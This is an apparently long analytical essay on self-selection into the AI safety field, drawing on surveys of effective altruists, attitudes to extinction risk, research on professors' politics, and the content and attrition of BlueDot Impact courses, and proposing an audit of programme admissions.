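In April 2022 the researchers surveyed 938 students at the same university. They called it a survey of student values to avoid attracting effective altruists, and paid each participant $20. Only 7.4% of the students could explain what effective altruism was. After reading a one-page introduction, 8.8% counted as very sympathetic, which meant scoring at least 5 out of 7 both on agreement and on wanting to learn more. Only 14.5% of this sympathetic group had known beforehand what effective altruism was.

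Students who already knew about effective altruism scored no higher on either scale than those who didn't. They were more likely to have high scores on the SAT (the American college admissions test), to study computer science, political science or psychology, and to have heard of writers such as Sam Harris and Nick Bostrom. So people who come across effective altruism seem to differ from others in what they study and read, while those who like it once they've heard of it differ in their values. A student group that waits for people to find it will select for what they study and read before their values play a part.

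Liking the ideas also led to very little action. In the survey, 27% of students said they would be interested in a newsletter, but only 2.3% clicked on the link at the end, and at most two of them subscribed. Around 43% could imagine changing career to do the most good. Nobody knows how many will, but the newsletter figures suggest far fewer. The studies are therefore better evidence of who agrees with the ideas than of who would attend a reading group. Things that make people act, such as ambition, free time or a friend who is going, could filter people more strongly than the traits either scale measures.

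The researchers wanted to help effective altruism with its outreach and considered whether organisations could use the scales to choose people. They advised against using the scales for competitive applications, because anyone can see which answers would score highly.

### Effective altruists and organ donors

*Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026) compared 119 effective altruists with 65 people who had given an organ to a stranger and 176 members of the public of similar age, gender and nationality. The organ donors are a useful comparison because they have made a large sacrifice for a stranger but don't necessarily share effective altruism's ideas.

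The effective altruists enjoyed hard thinking more than the public did. They also did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of short puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong, and on problems that catch common errors of judgement. They reported about as much concern for people in trouble as the public did, but were worse at identifying emotions in written statements. The organ donors reported more concern than either group.

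The three groups did not differ significantly in actively open-minded thinking. This fits the student result, though a comparison of this size would probably miss a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. It conflicts with another study, still under way when Caviola and colleagues mentioned it, in which members of Giving What We Can, who pledge at least 10% of their income to charity, scored higher than Americans recruited online. Effective altruists may be somewhat more open-minded than other people, but these studies don't establish it. Law and colleagues did find that effective altruists are better at reasoning, but someone can be good at solving puzzles without looking for evidence against their own beliefs.

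Their results also show that questionnaires can be a poor guide to behaviour. The organ donors scored below the public on effectiveness-focus. But when all three groups chose between more and less effective charities, with a real dollar at stake in one of the choices, the donors picked the effective charity more often than the public did. A programme that relied on the questionnaire would have turned away people who favoured effective charities in practice.

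Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) asked the same people questions about morality for *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism*. Effective altruists and organ donors both extended moral concern to a wider range of people and animals than the public did, and agreed more that one should help whoever needs it most, however distant. Only the effective altruists were unusually willing to accept harm to a few people for the sake of many, scoring 0.96 standard deviations above the public and 1.18 above the organ donors. The effective altruists also cared less than the public about authority, reciprocity and property rights, and expressed less moral concern for friends and family.

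Some of these attitudes may come from temperament. The forum discussion *correlations between cause prioritization and the big five* quotes a paper on personality and moral judgement in which intellectual curiosity was the strongest predictor of judging actions by their consequences. If curious people lean towards consequentialism, and consequentialists towards effective altruism, a group that only meant to attract curious people would also end up with an unusual moral outlook.

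But these effective altruists had also joined the movement before they took part, so they could have learned their outlook from it. They were volunteers recruited through the movement's forum, a Giving What We Can chat channel and the philosopher Peter Singer's Twitter account. The researchers excluded 87 of the 206 who finished the survey for failing attention checks or sharing an internet address with another respondent. That probably made the data cleaner, but people who pass many attention checks may also be better than average at puzzles.

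### How bad extinction would be

People who work on existential risk usually think human extinction would be far worse than a catastrophe that a few people survive, because it would also prevent every future generation from existing. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested how many others agree. They adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit with three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everybody. Most people in every group ranked them in that order from best to worst, although only about two thirds of the Oxford students did. The researchers then asked the people who gave that ranking whether the gap was bigger between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% and everybody dying. They counted anyone who chose the second gap as finding extinction uniquely bad.

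| Group | Found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|
| US public | 19% |
| UK public | 23% |
| Oxford students | 37% |
| People whose top cause was reducing existential risk | 86% |

This is one of the largest differences in any of these studies, and it concerns values rather than beliefs about how likely extinction is. Schubert and colleagues suggested that finding extinction uniquely bad may be a key motive for working to prevent it.

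Their other results make it less clear that people already hold this judgement when they enter the field. When the researchers added a few sentences asking British participants to think about the long-term consequences, the share who found extinction uniquely bad rose from 23% to 50%. When they described a future without war, crime or sadness, it reached 77%. If one paragraph can change answers this much, years of reading Parfit and Bostrom could account for much of the 86%. That figure also represents only 24 of 28 people. Participants who scored as more reflective on the puzzles were somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, so the arguments may also persuade some people more quickly than others.

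Believing that extinction is likely is a separate matter, and seems to have surprisingly little effect on its own. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States and China how likely humans are to go extinct this century from any cause, and how high that probability would have to be for prevention to become society's very highest priority.

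| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate of the risk | 5% | 15% |
| Median risk needed for top priority | 30% | 40% |
| People whose estimate was below the risk they thought necessary | 71% | 64% |

The researchers then tried to lower the threshold. They asked half of a new American sample how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. Those people's median threshold for human extinction was then 9.5%, compared with 20% among people who weren't asked the question. But they gave extinction no more priority over healthcare, education and other current problems than the comparison group did. A short course on weighing probabilities against stakes didn't change people's priorities either.

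The larger New York survey supports the same conclusion. Students read an estimate that the chance of extinction this century was one in six, and about half then gave a figure of 10% or more. Nearly half of those students did not think reducing the risk should be a global priority. A recruiter who convinced everyone that the risk was 10% would therefore get only some of them to care about it.

These figures are fragile because many people struggle with probabilities and their answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In an earlier study that Coleman and colleagues cite, only 3.1% of participants expected extinction within 100 years. Even so, a recruit to AI safety may differ from the public more in how much extinction matters to them than in how likely they think it is.

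### Who thinks AI is dangerous

Much less is known about which traits lead people to estimate a high risk from AI in particular. The New York students, who were mostly new to the subject, read that some experts think uncontrolled AI poses the greatest risk of extinction, and that making AI safe might therefore be one of the world's most important problems. On average, they rated the argument's plausibility at 3.9 out of 7.

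Students who agreed with effective altruism also tended to accept the general argument about existential risk, with a correlation of 0.35. For the argument about AI, the correlation was only 0.15, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. The very sympathetic students scored about 0.7 standard deviations higher than the rest on the general argument and about 0.3 higher on the AI argument. So a group that recruited only people who were very sympathetic to effective altruism when they first heard of it would gain many more people who cared about extinction than people who already thought AI might cause it.

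Religious students also found the AI argument slightly more plausible, and students with higher SAT scores found it slightly less so. The researchers wondered whether high scorers are warier of radical claims that come with little explanation, but warned that the SAT link might be a fluke because they had tested many correlations. They did the study before ChatGPT came out, when far fewer students had used a system that could hold a conversation.

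Gender had no clear link with liking effective altruism in this survey, but men were more interested than women in a career reducing AI risk. Science and engineering students were more interested too. These differences could help explain why alignment researchers are mostly men, even if men and women respond similarly to the movement's moral ideas.

The best-known data on alignment researchers come from AE Studio's survey, reported in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024). It covered about 125 alignment researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and MATS, and about 250 effective altruists who did not work on alignment. On a five-point scale of how promising each cause was to work on, the effective altruists gave AI risk 3.84, below global health and animal welfare, but expected other effective altruists to give it 4.43 and rank it first. Even committed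 members of the movement can therefore be lukewarm about working on AI risk, and they may keep quiet about it because they think everyone else is convinced.

The alignment researchers were less agreeable and less conscientious than the effective altruists. They also put less weight on compassion and more on individual liberty. These differences make it risky to apply a psychological profile of effective altruists to people in AI safety.

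Berg and colleagues also reported that both groups were more neurotic (prone to anxiety and other negative emotions) than the general population, and suggested that this might be part of what draws people to these causes. The evidence for this explanation is poor. Their comparison group appears to have consisted entirely of Brazilians. About 1,500 effective altruists answered questions measuring neuroticism in an optional section of the movement's own 2018 survey. Researchers compared them with people of the same age and sex, and found that the men were less neurotic than other men.

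A statistical model using personality traits and moral values predicted the alignment researchers' opinions better than chance on questions such as whether to pause or dramatically slow AI development. On that question, the most informative trait was how much a person valued liberty. But support for a pause doesn't show how high someone thinks the risk is, because a person who puts it at 5% may want a pause and one who puts it at 30% may think a pause would fail. The respondents volunteered through online forums and were already doing alignment research, so the survey can't show what led them into it.

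Worrying about AI is different from estimating its risk. *Suspicious of AI?* (2025), a study of conspiracy beliefs about AI, measured how threatened people felt by asking whether AI often made them worried about society or scared that something would happen to them. A translator who expects to lose her job could score as high as someone who expects human extinction.

What people know or believe about AI may matter more than their personality. In Field's survey of AI experts, 41% of those less familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise AI systems that outperform their supervisors, agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly. Among those who knew the term, 15% agreed. Safety researchers in the sample will again account for some of that gap. But whether we can turn off such an AI is directly relevant to the probability of catastrophe, unlike a person's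 generosity or curiosity.

Familiarity also predicted how far people's estimates moved at the Harvard event on AI risk, where the audience's median rose from 50% to 70%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that people who knew less about the subject beforehand tended to shift more (a correlation of −0.38). These newcomers had chosen to attend, so they were probably a lot like the people who sign up for an introductory course.

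## What the politics of academics shows about self-selection into a profession

Sociologists have spent decades asking why American professors lean left, and whether they did before they joined the profession. Professors are the most closely studied example of a profession whose members share an outlook that nobody officially requires.

### How far professors lean

For *Faculty Attitudes Toward Diversity in their Disciplines*, Siddiqi, Shaw and Selterman (2026) surveyed 3,563 faculty at 80 American colleges and universities. About 66% placed themselves on the left, 18% in the middle and 17% on the right. Only 7.3% of those invited completed the survey, and its publisher, Heterodox Academy, campaigns for a wider range of viewpoints in universities.

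Voter records avoid the bias that arises in surveys when only some people choose to answer. Baum, Endara and Paulson (2026), in *Do Faculty Affect Student Partisanship?*, matched staff lists from 33 leading state universities to voter files. At the average university, 41% of faculty were Democrats and 12% were Republicans, and the rest had no major party or did not appear as registered voters. The Democratic share ranged from 35% in engineering to 63% in history.

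*How Politically Diverse Are University Faculty?* (Shaw and Siddiqi, 2026) reviewed 24 studies and found ratios of left to right between 2 to 1 and 82 to 1. The most rigorous studies tended to give the lowest ratios, partly because many of the others covered only elite universities or particular subjects. But nearly all of them found that faculty lean left, while only about a quarter of Americans call themselves liberal.

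### Why a profession might become one-sided

*Self-selection and “liberal” professions* (2015), a blog post about a book by the sociologist Neil Gross, compares professions to urns that red and green marbles fall into. If one urn ends up with too many green marbles, the green ones may have steered towards it, something at the mouth may have knocked red ones away, or some marbles may have changed colour inside. For professors, the equivalents are self-selection, discrimination and conversion, respectively.

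Gross favours self-selection. He thinks jobs acquire political reputations, much as nursing acquired a reputation as women's work. An article posted by the Stanford Graduate School of Education lists journalism, art and social work as jobs that attract liberals, and policing, farming and dentistry as jobs that attract conservatives. In his view, academic work came to look liberal for historical reasons, and young people have sorted themselves by that reputation ever since.

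In this theory, most conservatives never consider an academic career. Inside Higher Ed quotes Gross and his co-author Ethan Fosse as writing that the idea would "never cross the minds" of most committed conservatives, just as most committed liberals would never think of joining the police. Gross told UBC News in *A Q and A with Prof. Neil Gross* (2013) that he had not gone into sociology for political reasons, but that an academic career would have seemed less of a real possibility if his family had been conservative.

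The political scientists Matthew Woessner and April Kelly-Woessner also point to self-selection, but they put more weight on what students want from life. They found that conservative students cared more about achievement, orderliness and practical professions such as accounting, according to MPR News' *The professor track* (2008). If Gross is right, telling conservative students that they would be welcome in academia might bring many of them in, but if the Woessners are right, many would still prefer more practical professions.

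### Who goes to graduate school

Gross and Fosse (2012), in *Why are professors liberal?*, tested the older explanations using the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' lives and opinions. They pooled responses from 1974 to 2008, including those of about 325 professors. Using a method economists had developed to study pay gaps, they estimated how strongly each trait was associated with liberal views and how much of the political gap between professors and other people came from differences in those traits.

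Measured traits explained 43% of the gap. The important ones were having an advanced degree, earning little for one's level of education, tolerating controversial ideas, and being Jewish, non-religious or not belonging to a theologically conservative Protestant church. Gross and Fosse proposed the reputation theory partly to explain the rest, but acknowledged that their data could not test it directly. The 43% may overstate how much the older explanations account for, because tolerance for controversial ideas could be a result of liberal politics, or of working in a university, rather than a cause of either.

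A study that follows people over time can separate their beliefs before entering a profession from their beliefs after. Fosse, Jeremy Freese and Gross used a large American health study that had questioned the same people at ages 18 to 26 and again at 24 to 32. Inside Higher Ed reported the political views of all participants who had finished a bachelor's degree and of those who were seeking a doctorate. The last column of the table divides one share by the other.

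| | All graduates | Seeking a doctorate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 35% | 49% | 1.40 |
| Neither | 42% | 33% | 0.79 |
| Conservative | 23% | 18% | 0.78 |

Liberals were about 1.8 times as likely as conservatives to be seeking a doctorate (1.40 ÷ 0.78). But people who were neither liberal nor conservative were only as likely as conservatives to be seeking one. This is better explained by the profession attracting liberals than by it specifically repelling conservatives, which is a slight problem for Gross's theory. He could reply that his theory is about people with strong political identities, whom these broad categories don't separate out.

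Conversion seems to explain little of academics' liberal lean. Doctoral students were slightly more likely than people who had stopped after a bachelor's degree to have become more conservative. At one large university, the share of liberals among undergraduates rose from 61% to 69% during their studies. Baum and colleagues compared students there who had taken the same course with different instructors, and detected no effect of Democratic instructors on students' later party. Students did choose instructors who shared their politics, and this sorting was more than twice as strong in advanced courses as in introductory ones.

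The desire for money doesn't explain much either. Fosse and his colleagues found no link between materialism and avoiding a doctorate. In survey data the Woessners used, liberal and conservative students differed by only 0.1 on a four-point scale of how much they wanted to be well off, and moderates wanted it most.

Graduate school may not account for the whole imbalance. There were about 1.5 liberals for every conservative among the graduates, 2.7 among those seeking doctorates, and 4.8 among professors in Gross and Fosse's data for 2000 to 2008. These samples differ in age and in how people were questioned, and Fosse and his colleagues thought the doctoral students in their sample roughly resembled young professors. Still, something after enrolment could increase the imbalance by about the same factor again. Discrimination could do this, but so could conservative engineers going into industry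 after their doctorates.

### Letters from invented students

Fosse, Gross and Joseph Ma tested directly for discrimination with an audit, an experiment in which researchers send gatekeepers near-identical applications or enquiries that differ in one respect. They posed as undergraduates and emailed the directors of graduate study at leading departments of sociology, political science, economics, history and English. Some emails mentioned a few months of work on Barack Obama's presidential campaign, some mentioned the same for John McCain's, and some left politics out. Raters with differing political views judged how prompt, informative and warm the replies were.

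The directors answered the Obama emails slightly more often and slightly faster, but the differences were not statistically significant. Fosse, Gross and Ma concluded that their method would very likely have detected strong bias in these fields.

In *A Flawed Experiment*, Peter Wood, who led the National Association of Scholars, a group critical of liberal bias in universities, accepted the result but called it essentially worthless. He pointed out that few conservatives regarded McCain as one of their own. The researchers had considered using George W. Bush instead, but worried that directors might doubt the email was real. Wood took this worry as an admission of the hostility they were looking for. He also thought they had tested the wrong decision, because a director has little reason to discourage a qualified stranger who asks for information, and bias would be more likely when a committee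 chose whom to admit.

Yancey (2015), in *Both/And Instead of Either/Or*, agreed from experience. When he directed graduate study, he wanted as many applicants as possible and often skimmed their emails, so he might not have noticed a line about a campaign. He thought that both self-selection and discrimination made universities liberal, and that nobody had found a good way to compare their effects.

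Emails to academics can reveal bias, though. Milkman, Akinola and Chugh sent more than 6,500 professors meeting requests from invented prospective students, changing only the names. The response rates pointed to discrimination against women and ethnic minorities. But a name is harder to overlook than a campaign job, and meeting a student takes up a professor's time, whereas answering enquiries is part of a director's job. So the political audit is decent evidence that departments don't turn conservatives away at first contact, but weak evidence about what happens after that.

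### Professors who say they would discriminate

Some academics admit to political bias in hiring. Inbar and Lammers (2012), in *Political Diversity in Social and Personality Psychology*, asked members of a professional society to imagine two equally qualified job candidates and say whether they would lean towards the more liberal one. On a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much"), 37.5% chose 4 ("somewhat") or higher for themselves, and 44.1% did so for their colleagues. More liberal respondents were more willing to discriminate.

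Only 292 of the 1,939 people invited took part, and saying "somewhat" about an imaginary candidate is different from voting against a real one. People have also overstated the result. The Acton Institute's *Yep, the Social Sciences Really Are Biased Against Conservatives* quotes a 2015 review by José Duarte, Jonathan Haidt and others saying that 82% of liberals in the survey admitted some willingness to discriminate. That figure includes everyone who chose 2 on the 7-point scale. The review's main conclusion was more moderate and close to Yancey's. It attributed the shortage of conservatives in social psychology to a combination of self-selection, a hostile climate and discrimination.

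Recent surveys suggest that academia is still more welcoming to liberals than to conservatives. In a 2026 survey of American law professors, reported in ABA Journal's *Majority of law school faculty self-censor*, 81% said a liberal would fit in well at their school and 44% said a notably conservative person would. Most said they themselves would not discriminate, but 56% thought their colleagues would at least sometimes be less likely to hire a conservative.

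These results don't contradict the audit. Its five subjects did not include social psychology or law, and hiring is a later and more important decision than answering an email. Discrimination can also be serious for the people it affects without explaining much of the imbalance, because a biased committee has few conservatives to reject if few apply.

The two sides also disagree about what counts as self-selection. Gross said that if conservatives stay away because universities seem unwelcoming, that is "still a self-selection story, as opposed to an exclusion story". Wood called it a chicken-and-egg problem, because the people already in universities help make them unwelcoming. Woessner, himself a conservative, suggested in AAUP's *Rethinking the Plight of Conservatives in Higher Education* that activists who exaggerate the mistreatment of conservatives may also be discouraging them.

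A profession can also seem more extreme than it is. When Haidt asked the conservatives in an audience of more than 1,000 social psychologists to raise their hands, three did. When Inbar and Lammers asked social psychologists privately, 6% called themselves conservative overall and about 18% called themselves conservative on economic questions. Conservatives were much more likely than liberals to report a hostile climate, and people who felt that hostility had a reason to keep quiet. Students judging the field by what its members said in public would have thought it even more liberal than it was.

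### How far the comparison carries over to AI safety

The example of professors shows that a profession can become lopsided with little or no bias in selection, because its reputation strongly affects who applies. The same could easily happen in AI safety, which is named for its purpose, whereas academic work has no official connection with liberal politics. Someone like Ines may never think of working in the field, however fair its programmes are. By Woessner's reasoning, critics who describe the field as a club for believers could make this worse, because sceptics who hear them may be put off applying.

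But the lack of detectable bias in the audit is weak evidence about how gatekeepers in AI safety behave. A graduate director who asked applicants how they voted would cause a scandal, whereas AI safety programmes openly ask why applicants care about the risks of AI, and many consider the answer an important part of the application. These programmes therefore have the information they would need to select on belief and a respectable reason to use it.

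The reason is respectable partly because beliefs about AI risk can be true or false. Inbar and Lammers noted that geologists needn't accept a colleague who thinks the earth is flat, but argued that political and moral beliefs often can't be false in that way. A claim that AI has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe is more like a claim about the earth than a view about taxes, so a reviewer may see rejecting Ines as a judgement of her competence. But nobody can yet show that Ines is wrong in the way geologists can show that the earth is round. Gross and his colleagues acknowledged that it was similarly hard in their own field to tell political bias from an honest scholarly preference for one theory over another.

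Sorting also does more damage when people sort on the question they will study. If most chemists are Democrats, outsiders can still trust what chemists say about chemistry. Sociologists' politics matter more, because they study inequality and other subjects on which the parties disagree. In AI safety, people enter the field because of their beliefs about AI risk, and outsiders later ask them about that risk as experts. If one group were 1.8 times as likely as another to enter, the difference would hardly matter in a chemistry department, but in AI safety it would noticeably shift the field's average risk estimate.

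AI safety is much younger than the academic profession, so its membership could change faster. Chin, Ortega and colleagues (2025), in *Politics of the professoriate*, followed the faculty of one state's public universities from 2014 to 2024. Among those registered to vote, the share who were Democrats fell by 6.8 percentage points, to 45%, mostly because the people who joined differed from those who left, while few individuals changed affiliation. Universities replace their staff slowly, but AI safety has grown so fast that at least 700 of its roughly 1,100 people in 2025 had arrived since 2022. If the field's reputation changed, a few years of new recruits could give it a very different range of views. Recruiting narrowly for a few years could also give the field a reputation that lasts for decades.

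### An audit of AI safety applications

An audit could show whether AI safety programmes favour applicants with high estimates of AI risk, but repeating Gross's experiment would probably reveal no such preference. Programmes want plenty of applicants, so their staff would answer a polite email from a sceptic. The audit would need to test a decision that matters and make the difference in applicants' views obvious to reviewers.

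A programme could take 200 real applications from an earlier round, with the applicants' permission, and write four versions of the passage about AI risk in each. Each version would pair an estimate of either 40% or 0.5% with either a good or a bad argument for it. Everything else would stay the same, including the CV and coding scores. The table shows which versions should do better if reviewers select for conclusions, and which if they select for openness, judged by how well applicants handle the arguments.

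| Passage about AI risk | Selecting for conclusions | Selecting for openness |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, well argued (a worried Ines) | Does better | Does better |
| 40%, badly argued (Karl) | Does better | Does worse |
| 0.5%, well argued (Ines) | Does worse | Does better |
| 0.5%, badly argued | Does worse | Does worse |

If reviewers cared only about technical skill, all four versions would do equally well. Each version should also give the same convincing reason for wanting the place, for example that even a small chance of extinction justifies a career reducing it. Otherwise reviewers might mark down applications with low estimates because they doubted the applicant would stay in the field, and the audit could not separate the effect of the risk estimate from the effect of how concerned the applicant seemed.

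Each version would go to a different reviewer, for a total of 800 readings. If about a quarter of applications normally pass, the programme would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a nine-percentage-point gap between the pass rates for high and low estimates. The programme should also ask reviewers to score the quality of the reasoning. If independent readers from both sides had rated the two well-argued passages equally good but the programme's reviewers scored the sceptical one lower, the programme would know that its reviewers were mistaking agreement for good reasoning.

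Outsiders would struggle to run such an audit by deception. An invented applicant wouldn't get far through a process as long as MATS's, and fake applications would take reviewers' time away from real applicants. A programme could instead warn its reviewers that it will include edited applications at some point during the year, without saying what it has changed. Some reviewers might then judge more fairly than usual. Fosse, Gross and Ma had the same problem, because accusations of liberal bias were already in the news. At MATS, the audit would have to include the mentors as well as the staff who do the first screening.

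MATS has published a lot about its admissions, but those figures can't replace an audit because they compare real applicants, who differ in many ways besides their beliefs. If applicants who worry about AI risk do better, it may be because they have read more or had more practice at research.

Even a perfect audit would miss the people who never apply. To include them, researchers could run something like the study of doctoral students, but ask about AI risk instead of politics. They could ask several thousand computer science students how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, then check a few years later who had applied to an AI safety course or fellowship. Tracking applications would work better than tracking jobs, because the field is so small that a random sample of that size might contain only one or two people who ended up working in it.

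## What reading groups and introductory courses select and change

Students in a study like that would mostly meet AI safety through a reading group or an introductory course, many of which are based on a single syllabus. In late 2020, the only regular AI safety activity in Cambridge, England, was a group that met to discuss a paper or blog post. Keen newcomers tended to leave because they lacked the background to follow the discussion. Richard Ngo offered to put together a seven-week curriculum, and ten leaders of AI safety groups around the world tried it in early 2021. The organiser of the next round, that summer, expected about 50 applications and received more than 250.

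BlueDot Impact grew out of this course. By the end of 2023, it estimated that over 100 local groups were using its curricula to run their own courses. Landes, in *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses (2026)*, explains that groups can still do this largely without asking permission. Using a shared curriculum saves volunteers a lot of work, but anything missing from its reading list will also be missing from many groups' courses.

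In the summer 2021 round, for example, the organisers advertised mainly on mailing lists for AI safety and effective altruism, so most people who saw the advert probably had some connection with one or the other. They offered every applicant a free book about AI safety, accepted 168 people and put them in groups of about five with similar levels of knowledge. Each week for seven weeks, participants read for about two hours and then met online for 90 minutes with a facilitator, who had a guide with discussion prompts. They could then spend four weeks on an optional project. Student groups often run a broader course on effective altruism first, with about eight weekly meetings that cover AI as one of several topics.

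Courses now push people harder towards a next step. In the last unit of BlueDot Impact's AGI Strategy course, participants choose a focus, make a plan and look at further courses and programmes. BlueDot made helping its top students find opportunities a priority for 2024, and was already working with recruiters to identify promising alumni. A course therefore selects people at the end as well as at the start, and employers may later treat completing it as a sign of motivation.

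### Whom the courses invite

BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* describes its intended reader as someone who has read some essays, watched the talks and doesn't think "the people building AGI have a serious plan for making it go well". Ines expects developers to notice and correct dangerous behaviour in time, so she may well disagree with the advert before she reaches the application form. The same page quotes four prominent people, including the heads of Anthropic and Google, on how powerful or dangerous AI could become, but nobody who thinks the danger is overstated.

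The invitation is otherwise broad. BlueDot Impact tells people who aren't sure they fit to apply anyway, and recent groups have included teachers, lawyers and community organisers. But it also suggests that applicants first ask themselves whether they will act on the course within six months. Someone who wants to find out whether AI is dangerous can't honestly promise that, because what they do will depend on what they conclude. Ines could promise to write up her objections, though she might reasonably doubt that BlueDot had that kind of action in mind.

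*Course Intake Form*, from a local group that runs the course in person, takes about 15 minutes to fill in, far less than a MATS application, so it probably puts off few people. The course takes five hours a week, which is probably a bigger deterrent.

### How much of the reading argues against high risk

BlueDot Impact divides the current AGI Strategy course into 25 sections, and the last seven form a unit on how to contribute. Only one of the other 18, "Examining the objections", has a title that is plainly about reasons to disagree, though other sections could include sceptical readings. It comes late in the course, near the end of the fourth unit, after sections on loss of control, authoritarianism and biological misuse and just before participants make their own assessment of the situation.

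In reading lists from earlier in 2026, ten sections of BlueDot Impact's Units 1 to 4 contained 28 core readings.

| Part of the course | Sections counted | Core readings | About disagreement among experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1, the race to AGI | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Unit 2, AI progress | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Unit 3, pathways to harm | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Unit 4, defences | 3 | 6 | 0 |

One of the three readings about disagreement sets out common ground between *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely rapid progress, and "AI as Normal Technology", which predicts that AI will change the world more gradually. Another core reading examines how real the risk of AI-assisted bioterrorism is. Judging by their titles, none of the 28 readings mainly argues that catastrophe is unlikely.

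The openly sceptical pieces were optional. One argued that powerful AI is decades away, and another that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, is implausible. Both disputed how fast AI will improve, which leaves open whether developers can control it.

*Technical AI Safety Reading List*, an adaptation of the Cambridge syllabus, starts with a week of three required readings on artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, none of which argues that the risk is low. The six optional readings for that week include a summary of a report by Eric Drexler, who argues that advanced AI could consist of many separate services instead of a single agent with its own goals. Objections are less necessary in an opening week that defines terms than they would be in a later week on danger.

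Other courses vary in how much room they give to counterarguments. *Threat 1*, a reading list on losing control of AI, includes Katja Grace's long post of counterarguments, with a note suggesting that the post be required. By contrast, *Reflections on Lens Academy AI Risk Fundamentals* describes a course built around one main book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The reviewer, who took the course, admired how it made people recall, discuss and reflect on what they read. These are good ways to teach, but they will also fix one side of an argument more firmly in people's minds, and a one-sided reading list sways open-minded readers most.

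Organisers could argue that a course for people who want to reduce a risk should spend most of its time on how to reduce it. Some participants want that. *Completing the BlueDot AGI Strategy Course*, by someone who works on science and innovation in Nigeria, praises the course for moving from understanding the situation to thinking about what one can do. Others want more help judging the risk itself. One person who had done the Cambridge readings wished they had included more counterarguments, and had heard that Stanford's AI safety group had added some.

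### What happens to people's views

The most useful public data on changes of view come from the summer 2021 course. In a feedback form at the end, 42% of respondents said they had become more concerned about AI risk, 5% said they had become less concerned, and 49% reported no change. Those who had become more concerned gave reasons such as a better understanding of how AI could go wrong and the small number of people working on the problem. Those who had become less concerned felt they understood the subject better but also saw how much researchers disagreed.

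Only 83 of the 168 people accepted filled in the form. About 120 had attended at least three quarters of the discussions, so even some regular attenders are missing. The organisers emailed everyone a drop-out form after the first week but later thought they should have done more with it. They published no figures on what people who left believed. If none of the 85 missing people became more concerned, the share of all those accepted who did was 21%, and if all 85 did, it was 71%. Neither extreme is likely, but if 32 of the missing people became less concerned and the other 53 didn't change, the course lowered more people's concern than it raised.

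Two courses can produce the same risk estimates among finishers for different reasons. In an invented example, 100 people start each course, all estimating the risk at 15%, and 60 finish. Course A raises more estimates than it lowers, and people's views don't affect whether they finish. Course B lowers as many estimates as it raises, but most people whose estimates fall then drop out.

| Change in estimate | A: all who started | A: finishers | B: all who started | B: finishers |
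|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rose from 15% to 25% | 45 | 27 | 30 | 27 |
| Stayed at 15% | 40 | 24 | 40 | 24 |
| Fell from 15% to 5% | 15 | 9 | 30 | 9 |
| Average afterwards | 18% | 18% | 15% | 18% |

Both courses could truthfully report that their finishers' average rose from 15% to 18%. Comparing each finisher's first and last answers wouldn't distinguish the courses, because the finishers in both did change. Asking the 40 people who left would, since their average is 18% in course A and 10.5% in course B. One question by email would be enough, if people answered it.

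Some people's estimates of AI risk change a lot. One person who had left a job to study AI safety and planned to take BlueDot's course wrote on a blog that their estimate had risen from 10% to 50%. People whose estimates fall to 1% have less reason to record the change publicly.

The same problem affects *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a survey of people at a Harvard event on AI risk. Its results cover only the 89 people whose answers before and after could be matched, which leaves out anyone who left early or skipped the second survey. The problem may be smaller here, because an evening event probably loses fewer people than a course lasting several weeks.

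Researchers know more about what people did after a course than about what they believed. The 2022 alignment course received 450 applications and accepted 342 people, of whom 18 already worked on AI safety. Its organisers later looked up all 342 online and sent out a survey in January 2024. They found 123 working on AI safety roughly full time, an increase of 105. The search included people who had dropped out of the course, but it did not record anyone's estimate of AI risk.

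Of those 105 people, 85 had written in their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety. The other 20 had planned something else or had no career plans, and the organisers believed that most of them would not have entered the field without the course. By this count, the course mainly helped people do what they already wanted to do. Responses to the 2021 form were similar. On average, respondents put their chance of an AI safety career at 68%, and recalled that it had been 57.5% before the course. The 2022 figures would be more convincing with a comparison group, such as the 108 applicants who didn't get an offer.

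At the start of 2023, BlueDot Impact didn't know whether students did the readings and had only patchy reports of who came to discussions. By the end of the year it was tracking both. Its review of that year uses testimonials to illustrate what students gained, but these come from satisfied students who finished the course and don't measure how their views changed.

*Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* brings together several other surveys, but none of its published results compares the same people's views before and after a course. It reports that most of the 61 people surveyed about the Cambridge course planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship next. Another survey, by AI Safety Support, reached many people who had never used the organisation's services, but one of the people who ran it guessed that half the respondents came from the audience of Rob Miles,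 who makes AI safety videos.

In the comments, someone from Alignment Jam, which ran short research hackathons, offered to privately share data on participants' attitudes before and after its first two events. The public therefore can't see whether anyone's estimate changed or whether the organisers followed up people who left early. Alignment Jam had also surveyed 70 people in depth about arguments for AI risk, which the commenter summed up as "what converted you". A survey like that can show which arguments work on converts, but not how many other people heard the same arguments and remained unconvinced.

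### People who did not come round

A data scientist who helped run effective altruism's group in Finland took the Cambridge course and still couldn't form a view on AI risk. She had a master's degree in computer science and had worked in machine learning for several years. She liked effective altruism but found its worry about AI strange, and for a long time she avoided the question by telling herself she didn't know enough or wasn't talented enough to work on it. When she read *Superintelligence*, she found parts of it so odd that she took the risk less seriously. She found Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* more credible but was still unsure.

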